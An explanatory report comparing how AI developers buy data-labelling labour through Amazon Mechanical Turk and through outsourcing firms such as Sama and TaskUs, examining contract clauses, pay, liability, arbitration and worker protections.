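# Amazon Mechanical Turk and outsourced data work for AI: contracts, pay and accountability compared

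## Two ways of buying human labour for AI data

Data work is human labour that produces, labels or checks data for AI systems, or does a task that an AI system is supposed to do. Data workers include people who draw boxes around cars in photographs or read sentences aloud so that a voice assistant can learn an accent, but not the engineers who design the models. AI developers rarely employ data workers themselves and usually buy the work from outside. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) identifies two main ways of doing so: through online platforms and through business process outsourcing firms.

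Crowdwork consists of small online tasks open to a large pool of people, who earn a fee per task and count as self-employed. The best-known crowdwork platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon ran from 2005 to 30 September 2026. Anyone, including companies, universities and private individuals, could become a "requester" and post tasks on the site, where strangers did them, often for a few cents each. Amazon called each task a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT, and requesters paid workers per HIT.

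A business process outsourcing (BPO) firm takes over a whole function of another company, such as payroll or customer phone support, and supplies the staff, managers and premises. In data work, the BPO firm is the vendor, and the company that buys from it, often an AI developer, is the client.

### What data workers do

Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, sorted the work into three kinds of task. They surveyed 908 workers on a French platform in 2018 and interviewed workers, platform owners and AI companies.

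In the study, "AI preparation" means the work done before a model exists. People have to create the raw data, for instance by recording five ways of asking a virtual assistant about the weather, and label it. Most commercial machine learning at the time of the study was "supervised", meaning that a model learned from examples paired with the right answer. After many pictures tagged "dog" or "other", it could sort pictures that nobody had tagged. One labelling task on the French platform was to mark the tomatoes and carrots in photographs of salads. A teacher who did it in her spare time guessed that it was for a nutrition app. Another worker, unemployed and living in the countryside, could not imagine why anyone would need it done.

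AI verification happens once the system is running. One interviewee spent six months listening to clips, mostly 3 to 15 seconds long, of people talking to a virtual assistant. She checked the assistant's transcript against each clip, corrected the mistakes and tagged any noise that might explain them.

In AI impersonation, people do the job that customers believe software is doing. This can be an honest stage of development, as when the founders of Julie Desk, a French start-up selling an email assistant that schedules meetings, answered every request by hand for eight months to learn which patterns to program. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) describes a deceptive case, in which "smart" cameras in French shops were meant to alert guards to shoplifters automatically, but workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo, Madagascar, were watching the footage and raising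 the alerts. In a criminal case over a similar arrangement, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged that the shopping app nate, sold to investors as fully automated, had an automation rate of effectively zero, and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, 2025).

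The categories in the scheme overlap, as Tubaro, Casilli and Coville admit. The woman correcting transcripts was also producing training data. Julie Desk's operators later approved every reply before it went out and corrected about a fifth of them, so they were both checking the AI's work and standing in for it.

Researchers also disagree about whether people who screen posts for social media companies count as data workers. *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) excludes them unless their decisions feed into AI production. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) includes them because their decisions become examples for training automatic filters. The two definitions are close in principle, but an outsider can rarely tell which moderators' decisions end up in a training set, so the choice of definition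 changes who gets counted.

### One job, bought both ways

Suppose a company developing self-driving cars has 100,000 photographs of streets and needs a box drawn around every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in them.

On Mechanical Turk the company would have planned the job itself. In its documentation, Amazon told requesters to break a project into tasks that people could finish independently in a web browser. In Amazon's example, 10,000 images became 10,000 microtasks, so the street job would have become 100,000 HITs. The company would have written the instructions, set the reward and decided how many people should label each image. Asking for three people per image would have produced 300,000 "assignments", Amazon's word for one worker's attempt at one HIT, and given the company three sets of boxes to compare for each image. It could also have restricted the job to workers in a certain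 country, or to those who had done well on its earlier tasks.

The requester then posted the HITs on the marketplace. Workers chose which ones to accept, drew the boxes and submitted their work, and hundreds of people could work on the same project at once. The requester saw them identified by number, not name, according to *Mechanical Turk Revisited* in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. It then approved or rejected their work, and approval released the reward. If the requester did nothing, Amazon automatically approved the work at the end of the review period, which was 30 days under the standard policy in Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026).

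Tubaro, Casilli and Coville give rough market prices from around 2020. A simple category label cost one or two cents, and drawing a box around an object cost less than ten. Semantic segmentation, in which the worker marks which object every pixel belongs to, cost a few dollars an image. At these prices, labelling 100,000 images once would cost $1,000 or $2,000 for simple labels, less than $10,000 for a single box in each, and several hundred thousand dollars for segmentation. Images of busy streets need many boxes, which raises the cost, and having three people label each image triples it. These figures exclude the cost of the requester's own staff, who had to design the task and decide which answers to trust.

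A client that uses a BPO firm places one order instead of 100,000. Muldoon and colleagues studied this process at Sama, a data-work vendor with offices in Kenya and Uganda, visiting three sites in April and May 2023 and conducting 46 interviews with workers and managers. For the street job, the client and vendor would first agree on which objects to label, how precisely to label them, the required accuracy and the price. Miceli and Posada report that the price per piece is significantly higher than on a platform.

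The vendor then finds the staff. Sama kept records of its employees' skills, with a separate category for street scenes, so that it could quickly assign trained people to a large project. Before annotation starts, employees may pick out the images that are clear and well lit enough to be worth labelling. Managers pass the client's instructions to the annotators, who work in the vendor's software or the client's. Quality analysts, often former annotators on slightly higher pay, check the results, and supervisors check the analysts' work. When someone finds a case that the instructions do not cover, such as a cyclist reflected in a shop window, the question goes back to the client, who can change the instructions for everyone.

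Every project at Sama had to aim for at least 95% accuracy, and clients building autonomous vehicles sometimes demanded 98% or 99%. If accuracy is measured per image, a 95% threshold allows errors in 5,000 of the 100,000 photographs, and a 99% threshold allows errors in 1,000. Clients audited the work themselves and returned anything that fell short for Sama's staff to redo. Once the batches pass, the vendor delivers the finished dataset and the client's engineers train the model on it.

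A Mechanical Turk requester designed the tasks, explained them and inspected the results, while a vendor's client pays the vendor to do most of this. Muldoon and colleagues add that a requester could refuse to pay for bad work but typically could not send it back to the platform to be redone. Their account of outsourcing rests on one specialist vendor, and partly on presentations by its management, so it is best read as describing the process at its most orderly. The data firms that Tubaro and colleagues visited in Madagascar also trained and supervised their staff, but in crowded suburban offices and often with precarious finances.

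### Where the two arrangements came from

Mechanical Turk began as a way to find duplicate product pages on Amazon's own site. Tens of thousands of them appeared around 2000, as the company expanded beyond books. Amazon's engineers tried to write software to find them and gave up. People could spot duplicates easily, but there were too many pages for a small team to check. According to IEEE Spectrum, Amazon manager Venky Harinarayan patented a "hybrid machine/human computing arrangement", in which a computer split the job into pieces (a hundred pages of can openers, for example) and sent each piece to a person over the internet. It worked well enough that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, decided to sell it to other businesses, and the service launched in 2005. It was named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing "machine" with a human player hidden inside, and Bezos called it "artificial artificial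 intelligence".

The most important use of Mechanical Turk in the history of AI was to label ImageNet, the collection of photographs with which deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, showed its power in 2012. More than 50,000 people labelled its 14 million images by hand, and Tubaro and colleagues note that the project recruited, managed and paid them through Mechanical Turk. Requesters also used the site for opinion surveys and academic experiments, which were not data work.

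Outsourcing firms are older than crowdsourcing platforms. The industry grew quickly in the 1990s and 2000s, when the internet made it cheap to run a company's accounts, personnel records or customer service from another country. Call centres became its most familiar service, and data work was a later addition. Tubaro and colleagues found that data-work firms in Madagascar and Egypt followed the example of the call centres that had served overseas businesses since the 1990s. The Malagasy firms worked mainly for French clients, and the Egyptian ones for companies in China and the Gulf. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a study of annotation firms in India, describes a shift from crowdsourcing to outside vendors, "ostensibly for better quality control". Pidoux and colleagues have since mapped 17 major firms doing data work across 43 of Africa's 55 countries.

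Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, about five weeks after the news broke, and gave no specific reason, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). The site had been declining for years as workers moved to competing platforms and AI took over some of the simple tasks that had been its staple. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) points out that overall demand for human data work has grown, but much of the newer money goes to firms that offer selected workers and expert judgement. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) makes the same point from the workers' side. Kauffman, who lived on Mechanical Turk income after an illness and later became an organiser there, argues that the closure does not settle who is responsible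 for the people doing this work.

Mechanical Turk has closed, but Microworkers and other platforms still use variants of its way of contracting. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) lists Microworkers, Clickworker and Toloka among eleven major platforms in use in that country. Mechanical Turk also remains worth studying because most research on crowdworkers' pay was done there. In 2020, Tubaro, Casilli and Coville criticised the literature for relying too heavily on the site, which had few users outside the United States. Much of what can be said about earnings on the surviving platforms is therefore extrapolated from Mechanical Turk.

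### Crowdworkers and employees

The field's terms do not clearly distinguish the two arrangements. Bezos used the word "microwork" in 2006 for a task worth a penny on Mechanical Turk. Leila Janah, the founder of Sama, used the same word for her plan to bring digital jobs to underemployed people in East Africa. It could thus mean work done by a self-employed person at home or by an employee at a desk in Nairobi, and later terms such as "ghost work" were no more exact. Muldoon and colleagues proposed classifying the work by whether the worker is a self-employed member of a crowd or an employee on the organisation's premises, and by what sort of organisation arranges it.

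| Who arranges the work | Self-employed crowdworkers | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Outside company offering many kinds of work | Generalist platform (Mechanical Turk, Microworkers) | Generalist BPO firm |
| Outside company specialising in AI data | AI data platform (Appen) | AI data BPO firm (Sama, CloudFactory) |
| The AI developer itself | Internal platform (Microsoft's UHRS) | In-house data staff |

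These are ideal types, and real companies combine features of both. Tubaro and colleagues instead describe a continuum from market to firm, which includes, in the middle, platforms that train and supervise contractors for particular clients.

They also doubt that the divide between the columns matters as much to workers as most writing on the subject assumes. In their view, low pay and weak bargaining power come from outsourcing itself, because the AI developer keeps the profits and sets the standards while someone else is responsible for the workers. The employees they met in Madagascar had contracts, office equipment, colleagues and fairly steady pay, but the contracts were short, wages arrived late and pay was falling behind inflation. Muldoon and colleagues put more weight on employment, partly because people who share a building can strike more easily than strangers scattered across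 the world.

The fieldwork by Tubaro and colleagues is not enough to choose between the two ways of buying labour. Its three main cases, France, Madagascar and Venezuela, differ in much besides employment status, and the team says its data do not allow strict comparison between countries. It helps to consider contract, pay, control and liability separately.

A Mechanical Turk worker took on one HIT at a time and had no further obligations after submitting it, whereas an annotator at a vendor has an employment contract with the vendor, not with the AI developer. Mechanical Turk paid a fixed sum for each accepted unit, however long it took, while outsourcing firms generally pay wages. Control covers who writes the instructions, who judges the result and who can reject it. The buyer sets the standard in both arrangements, but at a vendor a human manager stands between buyer and worker. Liability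 concerns whom a worker can hold legally responsible for missing pay or for harm caused by the work. Vendor employees have already raised that question in court, with content moderators in Africa bringing cases against Meta, the owner of Facebook, over conditions at subcontractors such as Sama.

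## The Mechanical Turk contract, clause by clause

Everyone who posted or did tasks on Mechanical Turk accepted the same standard contract, the *Participation Agreement*, by registering or simply by using the site. Other documents came with it, including an Acceptable Use Policy, the pricing page and any further rules that Amazon Mechanical Turk, the Amazon subsidiary that ran the marketplace, might post.

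Amazon would not negotiate the contract even with a state university, which had more leverage than an individual worker. In 2022 the business office of the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse reviewed the contract because researchers there wanted to post tasks. It objected to the clauses on indemnity, arbitration and governing law, which conflicted with state rules. Amazon refused to change any of them, according to UW-La Crosse's *Assumption of Risk Agreement* (2022), a form on which department chairs accepted the risk so that their researchers could go ahead.

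### Who was bound to whom

Every task involved a worker, a requester and Amazon, but the agreement treated it as a transaction between the worker and the requester only. In section 2, Amazon described the site as a "venue" where requesters asked for tasks and workers did them. Amazon stated that, except for work it posted itself, it was "not a party to the transactions", had no control over the quality, safety or legality of the tasks or over what they paid, and was "not responsible for resolving any disputes" about them.

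Under Section 3.5, a worker performed tasks for requesters "as an independent contractor", meaning a self-employed person who sells a service, and was not an employee of the requester or Amazon. Requesters promised not to engage anyone in a way that might jeopardise that status. Although courts do not always accept such a label, Amazon's terms asserted that workers were contractors and therefore had no protection under labour law, as Cherry (2025) notes in *Lost in a Crowd*, a report for a network of trade-union lawyers.

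Under the Mechanical Turk agreement, requesters and workers made their promises to Amazon. Requesters promised to describe tasks accurately and not to reject work without good cause. Workers promised to do the tasks competently and without bots. Amazon supplied no separate contract between workers and requesters. They relied on the posted task, with its instructions and reward, and on the rules each had accepted from Amazon.

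A requester and Amazon could therefore each send a complaining worker to the other. Turkopticon, a group that helps workers review requesters, describes in its *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk* a requester who rejected work and then told the workers that their contract was with Amazon, so Amazon should face the consequences. Amazon replied to complaints, "we are unable to mediate in disputes between Workers and Requesters". The contract gave both positions some support, because workers had accepted their terms from Amazon and those terms kept Amazon out of disputes with requesters.

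Amazon did more than provide a "venue". According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, it reviewed account applications, checked identities and limited how many HITs a worker could do in a day. In Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools*, it described using machine learning and a team of investigators to detect fraud. This doesn't strictly contradict the agreement, because Amazon had disclaimed the responsibility to screen people but not the right to do so. Section 3.7 is harder to reconcile with being only a venue, because it allowed Amazon to keep requesters' tasks and the answers they paid for, and use both to improve its own machine-learning products.

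### What the worker gave up

Under section 3.3, the requester owned everything a worker produced "immediately upon your performance" of the task. Someone who drew boxes around the cars in a photograph lost any claim to the boxes on finishing, before the requester had looked at the work or paid for it. If local law did not let ownership pass automatically, workers assigned it to the requester for no extra money. They also waived their moral rights, which in many countries let an author demand credit and object to changes.

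Section 3.2 let the requester reject a task "for good cause", and rejection cancelled the payment. The ownership clause had no exception for rejected work, so a requester could refuse to pay and still own the result.

An earlier version of the agreement, as it stood in November 2012, was harsher because it let a requester reject work for any reason and still keep it. *Taking a HIT* (McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) analysed 1,092 comments on that version by 391 American workers. Contractor status drew the most comments (228), followed by the right to reject work without paying (208). One worker described a requester who admitted he did not know what he was doing, but left the rejection in place and "got free data".

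Amazon later revised the agreement to require good cause. In *Amazon Updated Amazon Mechanical Turk Terms*, a forum thread about the revision, a worker posting as electrolyte thought the new rule would mainly give workers something to quote when they complained to requesters. Another worker doubted that Amazon would enforce it, since Amazon usually answered messages about requesters by saying it did not get involved.

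The agreement did not define good cause, and Amazon had declined to judge disputes, so the requester decided whether it had good cause to reject work. Amazon told workers in its FAQs that requesters could reject work "if they believe the answer is wrong". It took a stricter line in its guide for developers, which Turkopticon quotes, calling it inappropriate to penalise a worker for an error that came from unclear instructions, but the guide was only advice. A worker who thought a rejection unfair could write to the requester, which meant disclosing their name and email address, but no clause expressly obliged the requester to answer.

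As contractors, workers also had no right to the holiday pay, sick leave, health insurance or pensions that Amazon or a requester might give its employees. They agreed that they could not claim workers' compensation, the insurance that covers American employees for injuries at work, so a worker who strained a wrist after months of clicking would have had to pay for the treatment. They took on responsibility for obeying legal limits on working hours, which is normally an employer's duty.

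Under Section 4.8, each user was also responsible for calculating and paying their own taxes, although Amazon could withhold tax from workers' earnings and report those earnings to the authorities. Workers had to supply their tax details before they could do any HITs.

Section 8, the indemnity clause, troubled UW-La Crosse most. It required users to cover Amazon's losses if a third party brought a claim connected with their tasks. The university feared becoming liable for another organisation's debts without the protection of the state's insurance. Workers accepted the same clause. If a worker pasted a copyrighted paragraph into an answer and the copyright owner sued Amazon, the worker had agreed to pay Amazon's reasonable legal fees and any damages. The indemnity also covered claims against Amazon arising from disputes between workers and requesters, although Amazon refused to help settle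 those disputes.

### When a worker counted as paid

Requesters either bought credit in advance or, with Amazon's approval, paid by invoice afterwards. For prepaid tasks, section 4.4 had an unusual-looking rule about when payment occurred.

Under the agreement, every worker appointed Amazon's sister company, Amazon Payments, Inc., as their agent to receive payment from requesters. If a requester approved 500 HITs by one worker at ten cents each, Amazon took $50 from the requester's credit, and Amazon Payments received it on the worker's behalf. The worker then counted as paid, and the requester owed nothing more. Amazon Payments still had to send the worker the $50, but the requester's debt remained settled even if it never did.

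The rule exists to spare a buyer from paying twice, but it also moved the risk of a failure at Amazon from the requester to the worker. The worker could claim only against Amazon, which in section 4.6 disclaimed liability for failures and delays in its payment service as far as the law allowed. Balances earned no interest and had no federal deposit insurance, and Amazon could pool them with other people's money and invest them before paying out.

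Workers were probably in little danger of losing their money this way. Amazon Payments was a licensed money transmitter, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Legal & Licenses*, and Amazon was unlikely to go bankrupt. The more realistic risk was that Amazon would withhold a balance. Section 4.5 let it restrict access to funds for as long as it thought necessary if it suspected abuse, faced a financial risk or knew of a dispute involving the account.

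The deemed-payment rule did not apply to invoiced tasks, but Amazon did not guarantee that requesters would pay and had no duty to pursue those who failed to.

Workers received their pay in US dollars through an American bank account or as an Amazon gift card. Those outside the United States got gift cards unless Amazon offered them the bank option. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates labour platforms, heard from a Mechanical Turk worker in Nigeria who received gift cards and would have preferred a bank transfer. The agreement treated the two as equivalent, although workers can't use an Amazon gift card for expenses such as rent.

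### Disputes with Amazon and the $600 ceiling

Section 10 required workers to resolve disputes with Amazon through binding arbitration, a private procedure with no judge or jury and little scope for appeal. They could go to court only if their claim was small enough for a small claims court. Federal arbitration law and the law of Washington State, where Amazon is based, applied wherever the worker lived.

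Some details favoured the worker. UW-La Crosse had expected to arbitrate in Washington State, but the last version of the agreement let users arbitrate by telephone, in writing, or in person in their own county. Amazon also promised to reimburse the arbitration fees on claims below $10,000 unless the arbitrator found them frivolous. High fees can make an arbitration clause unenforceable. Cherry cites *Uber Technologies v. Heller*, the 2020 case in which Canada's Supreme Court threw out Uber's terms, under which bringing a claim would have cost a full-time driver all or most of a year's gross income. Most Mechanical Turk workers would not have faced such a high cost.

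Workers and Amazon each agreed to bring proceedings only individually, which ruled out class actions, where one lawsuit covers many people with the same complaint. This made small claims hard to pursue. If an error by Amazon had cost 10,000 workers $20 each, their combined loss of $200,000 would have been enough to interest a lawyer. But each worker would have had to write to Amazon's registered agent in Tumwater, Washington, to start a separate arbitration over $20.

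The wording is less clear about claims against requesters. Section 10 opens with "any dispute relating in any way" to the tasks, which seems to include such claims, but the sentence on governing law refers to disputes "between you and us", where "us" is Amazon. Either way, the section contains no procedure designed for workers who want to challenge a rejection.

Section 9 limited what a worker could win from Amazon. It excluded indirect losses, including lost revenue, and capped everything else at the fees Amazon had earned from that person's tasks in the twelve months before the event. The fees came from requesters, on top of the workers' rewards. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* gives the basic rate as 20% of the reward and any bonus. For a worker who had earned $3,000 in rewards over the year, the calculation is:

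$3,000 × 0.20 = $600

That is about ten weeks of the worker's earnings. A newcomer with $50 in rewards would have had a ceiling of $10.

The ceiling varied with the kind of HIT. Requesters paid a further 20% of the reward on HITs with ten or more assignments, so $3,000 earned entirely from those would have raised the ceiling to $1,200. The minimum fee was one cent per assignment, which was half the reward on labels that paid two cents, so $3,000 of such work would have given a ceiling of $1,500.

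For most image-labelling work with a few people per image and rewards of five cents or more, $600 is the right figure. The higher fee mainly affected surveys. When Amazon introduced the fee in 2015, it told requesters that HITs with ten or more assignments made up less than 0.3% of the total (Society for Personality and Social Psychology [SPSP], 2015). That percentage understates the importance of these HITs to workers, because a survey with 500 respondents counted as one HIT.

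The cap protected only Amazon. A worker's duty to indemnify Amazon under section 8 had no upper limit, so the person earning $3,000 a year could recover at most $600 from Amazon but might owe it any amount. The cap applied only "to the fullest extent permitted by applicable law", so an arbitrator might have refused to apply it to some claims.

### Ending an account, or the whole site

Section 11 allowed Amazon to suspend or close an account "immediately without notice for any reason". A worker could normally withdraw the remaining balance, minus whatever Amazon calculated that they owed. If Amazon closed the account for a breach of the rules, the worker might forfeit the balance, and Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* allowed Amazon to withhold funds if it only suspected a breach. If Amazon expelled a requester, finished tasks that the requester had not yet reviewed counted as accepted,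 and the workers were paid for them.

Amazon could also change the agreement by posting a new version, which users accepted by continuing to use the site. Section 12.2 allowed it to shut the site down at any time without notice. When it closed the site in September 2026, it treated people better than the contract required, announcing the closure weeks ahead. It promised in Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026) to pay out all approved work, and gave requesters 30 days to review pending work. It later extended the deadline for workers to check their payment settings by a month, to 30 November. But the agreement did not entitle workers to notice pay or compensation for lost income.

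### What workers got in return

The arrangement appealed to many people. There was no interview and no boss, and workers could do tasks "whenever it's convenient", as Amazon Mechanical Turk put it. McInnis and colleagues list the freedom to choose jobs, rather than be assigned them by requesters, among the benefits of contractor status. Cherry, citing surveys by the International Labour Organization, reports that disabled people and carers, most of them women, seemed to accept low pay because they could work from home and fit tasks around family duties. Some of them could not have worked a fixed shift in an office.

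The clauses largely support the claim that workers could choose their tasks freely. Requesters decided who qualified for each HIT, but the agreement did not oblige anyone to accept one, and workers could return a HIT they had started without damaging their rating. Workers could also choose their hours. Each HIT had a time limit and Amazon capped the number per day, but there were no shifts and no minimum.

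Amazon allowed open entry but did not promise it. It could turn down an application, and if an applicant failed its automated identity check, the decision was "final". It did not accept American citizens living abroad.

No clause stopped workers from signing up with competing platforms, but they could not build up a business of their own. Both sides agreed to keep their dealings on the site, and requesters could not ask for a worker's email address or phone number, so a satisfied requester could not become a private client. Workers had to do the tasks personally, and they could only accept or decline the price the requester set. A self-employed decorator, by contrast, can keep a customer's number, send an assistant to do the job and negotiate the price.

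This arrangement suited workers better if they had another job. In the group that McInnis and colleagues studied, 57% had full-time jobs elsewhere. Someone whose main employer provided health insurance gave up little by doing HITs without it in the evening. The freedom to stop work was less valuable to people who relied on Mechanical Turk for their income, because they earned nothing when they stopped.

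A platform can offer flexible hours without most of the terms that protected Amazon. In 2025, Fairwork checked 16 platforms for, among other things, advance notice of contract changes and terms that leave workers reasonable legal recourse, without sweeping limits on liability or class-action waivers. Seven platforms met its standard for clear contract terms, including Prolific, which specialises in academic research. Mechanical Turk scored 0 out of 10 overall. A zero can mean that researchers found no evidence of good practice, which does not prove bad practice. There is less doubt about the contract terms, because the agreement contained a liability cap and a class-action waiver and let Amazon change the terms without notice.

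Elharefa, an Egyptian freelancing platform, rose from 1 to 8 in the same ratings, largely by rewriting its terms. It now promises 30 days' notice of changes, mediation when a client rejects work, and a chance for the worker to redo it. Fairwork cautions that somebody still has to check whether the new rules work in practice. Elharefa's freelancers also bid for larger jobs than a typical HIT. Mediation could easily cost more than a five-cent task is worth, but giving 30 days' notice of a new contract costs very little, whatever the tasks pay.

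## The outsourcing contract: client, vendor and employee

On Mechanical Turk, one standard agreement covered everybody, whereas outsourcing involves two contracts. The client buys data work from the vendor under a service agreement, and the vendor signs employment contracts with the people who do the work. A carmaker that sends street photographs to Nairobi for annotation therefore has a contract with the annotators' employer, but normally none with the annotators.

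The client and vendor usually split the service agreement into a master agreement, which sets the general legal terms, and a "statement of work" for each project, which lists the tasks, the fees and any targets. Meadows, a lawyer who wrote a drafting guide to outsourcing contracts, explains that most companies prefer this because they can add services later and negotiate only what differs.

Statements of work are hard to find. Appen's *Master Services Agreement* (2021), a template from one of the larger data companies, classes them as confidential, including their prices. Master agreements are easier to obtain, and Sama publishes its *Master Service Agreement* on its website. Listed companies also have to tell investors how easily their clients can leave, and TaskUs' *2025 Annual Report* is a useful source for this. TaskUs is a Texas outsourcing firm with about 65,500 staff, mostly in the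 Philippines and India, that sells customer support and content moderation as well as data work.

### Scope, price and quality

The statement of work specifies what the vendor has to deliver. Under Sama's terms, a change to it takes effect only when both companies have signed a change order. Appen gives the client an estimate of the extra cost and delay of a proposed change, and continues the original job until the two agree.

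The worker's contract can be much vaguer about the job. Members of the African Content Moderators Union told Pidoux and colleagues that vendors may hire people as "customer service representatives" and then have them label data, moderate posts and answer customers' questions. A title that broad probably lets the vendor move someone to a different project without negotiating a new contract.

Both master agreements leave the price to the statement of work, which can set it per unit or per hour. This choice determines whether the client or the vendor bears the cost of slow work. At an invented price of 60 cents for each of the 100,000 street photographs, the client pays $60,000. If a photograph takes five minutes, the job needs about 8,300 hours and the vendor receives $7.20 an hour. If crowded streets raise the time to seven and a half minutes, the job needs 12,500 hours and the vendor receives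 $4.80 an hour. At an hourly price of $7.20, the client would pay $90,000 for the slower job.

The vendor owes its employees wages for their time under either pricing method. If the client pays per unit, the vendor makes more money when they work faster, and it can press them to do so through daily targets. For a follow-up assessment of Sama, Fairwork (2025) interviewed 32 current and recent workers. Some said they met targets and corrected returned work outside their paid hours. Sama responded by changing its overtime policy to count all compulsory activities as paid time, and by calculating targets automatically from the team's average performance. A weakness of this method is that the target rises when the whole team works faster to meet it.

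TaskUs also agrees on minimum and maximum fees with its clients, who supply forecasts of how much work they will send. A minimum gives the vendor some income in a quiet month. Many of its contracts contain deadlines and "service levels" (measurable performance standards), and missing them can reduce its revenue.

Service agreements give clients a limited time to object to the results. Appen's template allows five business days. After that, or once the client puts the data to productive use, the work counts as accepted. Google's archived terms for its suppliers allowed ten business days unless the statement of work said otherwise. Sama's work counts as accepted on delivery by default, but the client has 30 days to report substandard work, and Sama then has up to 30 days to redo it. The client can recover its fee only if Sama fails to correct the work.

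Under Sama's terms, the client owns the finished data only if it pays for it. This is much better for the seller than the Mechanical Turk rules, under which a requester could reject a HIT, pay nothing and keep the result. The annotators do not share this protection, since they own nothing at any stage. Sama agrees to make its staff waive their moral rights, much as Mechanical Turk workers had to.

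### Secrecy, security and poaching

Clients send vendors material that they don't want competitors or the public to see, such as pictures from an unreleased product or their customers' private messages. Under Sama's agreement, the vendor can show confidential information only to people who need it and who have accepted secrecy rules at least as strict as those in the agreement. The vendor therefore has to hold every annotator on the project to the client's rules. TaskUs employees sign a confidentiality agreement when they start, which also transfers everything they produce to the company.

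The secrecy can extend to the client's identity. Before Miceli and Posada could study a data-work firm in Buenos Aires, the researcher on site had to sign an agreement not to disclose the clients' identities or details of their models. Sama's agreement also makes its own terms confidential, so an annotator can't expect to see the price of her work and compare it with her wage.

Workers feel that these rules restrict them from complaining. Of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work in the questionnaire by Pidoux and colleagues, 42 named strict confidentiality agreements and 52 named fear of reprisals for speaking up. The respondents were recruited through a union's network, so these proportions may overstate how common the problems are. Still, it is plausible that someone who has promised not to discuss a project will hesitate to describe its quotas to a journalist, even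 if the promise does not legally cover the quotas.

Data security affects where people work. TaskUs admits that employees have misused client systems and collected customers' card details, and it warns that somebody could photograph a screen. Some of its clients require staff to work on site, and fewer than 30% of its staff worked remotely or partly from home at the end of 2025. Of 67 respondents to the African questionnaire, 37 had worked only on site. A client can therefore rule out, on security grounds, the home working that attracted carers and disabled people to Mechanical Turk.

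Sama's agreement also contains a non-solicitation clause. During a project and for two years afterwards, the client may not approach the project's annotators with a job offer, though they can still answer a public advertisement. Sama accepts the same restriction on the client's staff, but the clause matters more to annotators hoping to join an AI developer than to the client's engineers.

### When the client leaves

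Sama's standard terms let either side end the agreement only for cause, such as a serious breach that the other side has not fixed within 30 days. A statement of work overrides these terms, so a client with enough bargaining power can negotiate easier exit terms. TaskUs reports that its contracts typically last one to three years and renew automatically, but that clients can often end them "for convenience" (without giving a reason) after a notice period. Some contracts impose a penalty for this. Clients can also send less work, give it to a competitor or ask TaskUs to move it to a cheaper site.

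These rights are powerful because the vendor depends on a few buyers. Meta alone provided 26% of TaskUs' revenue in 2025, and the ten largest clients provided 58%.

A client that leaves a vendor does not itself have to give the vendor's workers notice. When Facebook's moderation work moved from Sama to another vendor, Majorel, Sonia Kgomo and Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, who later helped to write the African study, lost their jobs shortly before their contracts expired. They and their union colleagues see the dismissals as part of a pattern of retaliation against organisers. More recently, Meta ended its contract with Sama altogether, and more than 1,000 Kenyan workers lost their jobs, according to WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026).

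The service agreement between client and vendor gives workers little help in a dispute. Sama's and Appen's agreements both exclude "third-party beneficiaries", people who could enforce a contract they had not signed. Suppose a client promised Sama that it would pay for counselling for Sama's moderators, then stopped paying. Sama could sue for breach of contract but might choose not to, to keep the client happy, and the moderators could not sue in its place. Any such case would go to a court in San Francisco under Californian law.

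Neither master agreement sets a minimum wage, a limit on hours or a right to breaks for the people doing the work. Nothing technical prevents the client from adding these terms, since it already specifies accuracy and security in detail. Fairwork has started a certification scheme to persuade AI developers to write labour standards into their contracts with suppliers. Without such terms, workers who want to hold the client responsible have to argue that it controlled their work in practice, as moderators in Kenya have done in court.

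The chain can also have more than two contracts. Sama reserves the right to use subcontractors. It is responsible to the client for their work, but their employees are one more contract removed from the client. About 1% of Sama's workforce comes through a separate provider in India.

### What employment adds

Appen's agreement with its clients resembles Sama's in most respects, but the people who label data for Appen are mainly independent contractors who choose tasks for a posted reward. A client buying from both companies might hardly notice this difference, which lies in the vendor's contract with the worker.

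Employees can claim protections that Mechanical Turk workers agreed to do without. These vary by country but generally include a minimum wage, limits on working time, paid leave, notice of dismissal and social insurance contributions. When Appen does use its own employees, its agreement makes it responsible for their tax, social security, unemployment and disability insurance, and workers' compensation.

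Fairwork found several of these protections in place at Sama. Workers in Kenya and Uganda earned more than the legal minimum and received their pay on time. Those on fixed-term contracts had private health insurance and annual, sick, maternity and paternity leave, which casual staff do not get. The company's policy on illness and injury now covers mental health conditions caused by the work, and mothers returning from leave do not have to work nights for at least five months.

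Moderators at TaskUs may be able to claim workers' compensation if the material they watch makes them ill, and the company warns its investors about the possible cost. Mechanical Turk workers had given up the right to claim it. The possible cost also gives TaskUs a financial reason to prevent the harm, although, as the company acknowledges, nobody yet knows the long-term effects of the work.

Employees usually have the right to form a union and bargain with their employer. Sama adopted a policy supporting these rights after Fairwork's first assessment in 2023, but by late 2025 it had not recognised any independent workers' body or taken any steps towards a collective agreement. One worker told Fairwork, "Freedom of speech is there on paper but not in practice." The African Content Moderators Union had still not managed to register in Kenya, which left it without legal standing or access to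 independent funding.

Strikes also create pressure, but Sama's service agreement weakens it on paper. The agreement lists strikes, along with floods and wars, as events for which Sama owes the client nothing if it was not at fault.

### Fixed-term contracts and the bench

Much of the value of being an employee comes from the requirements an employer must meet to dismiss someone. But a fixed-term contract ends automatically on an agreed date, so the vendor can let a worker go by not offering a new contract, without having to dismiss them or prove a reason.

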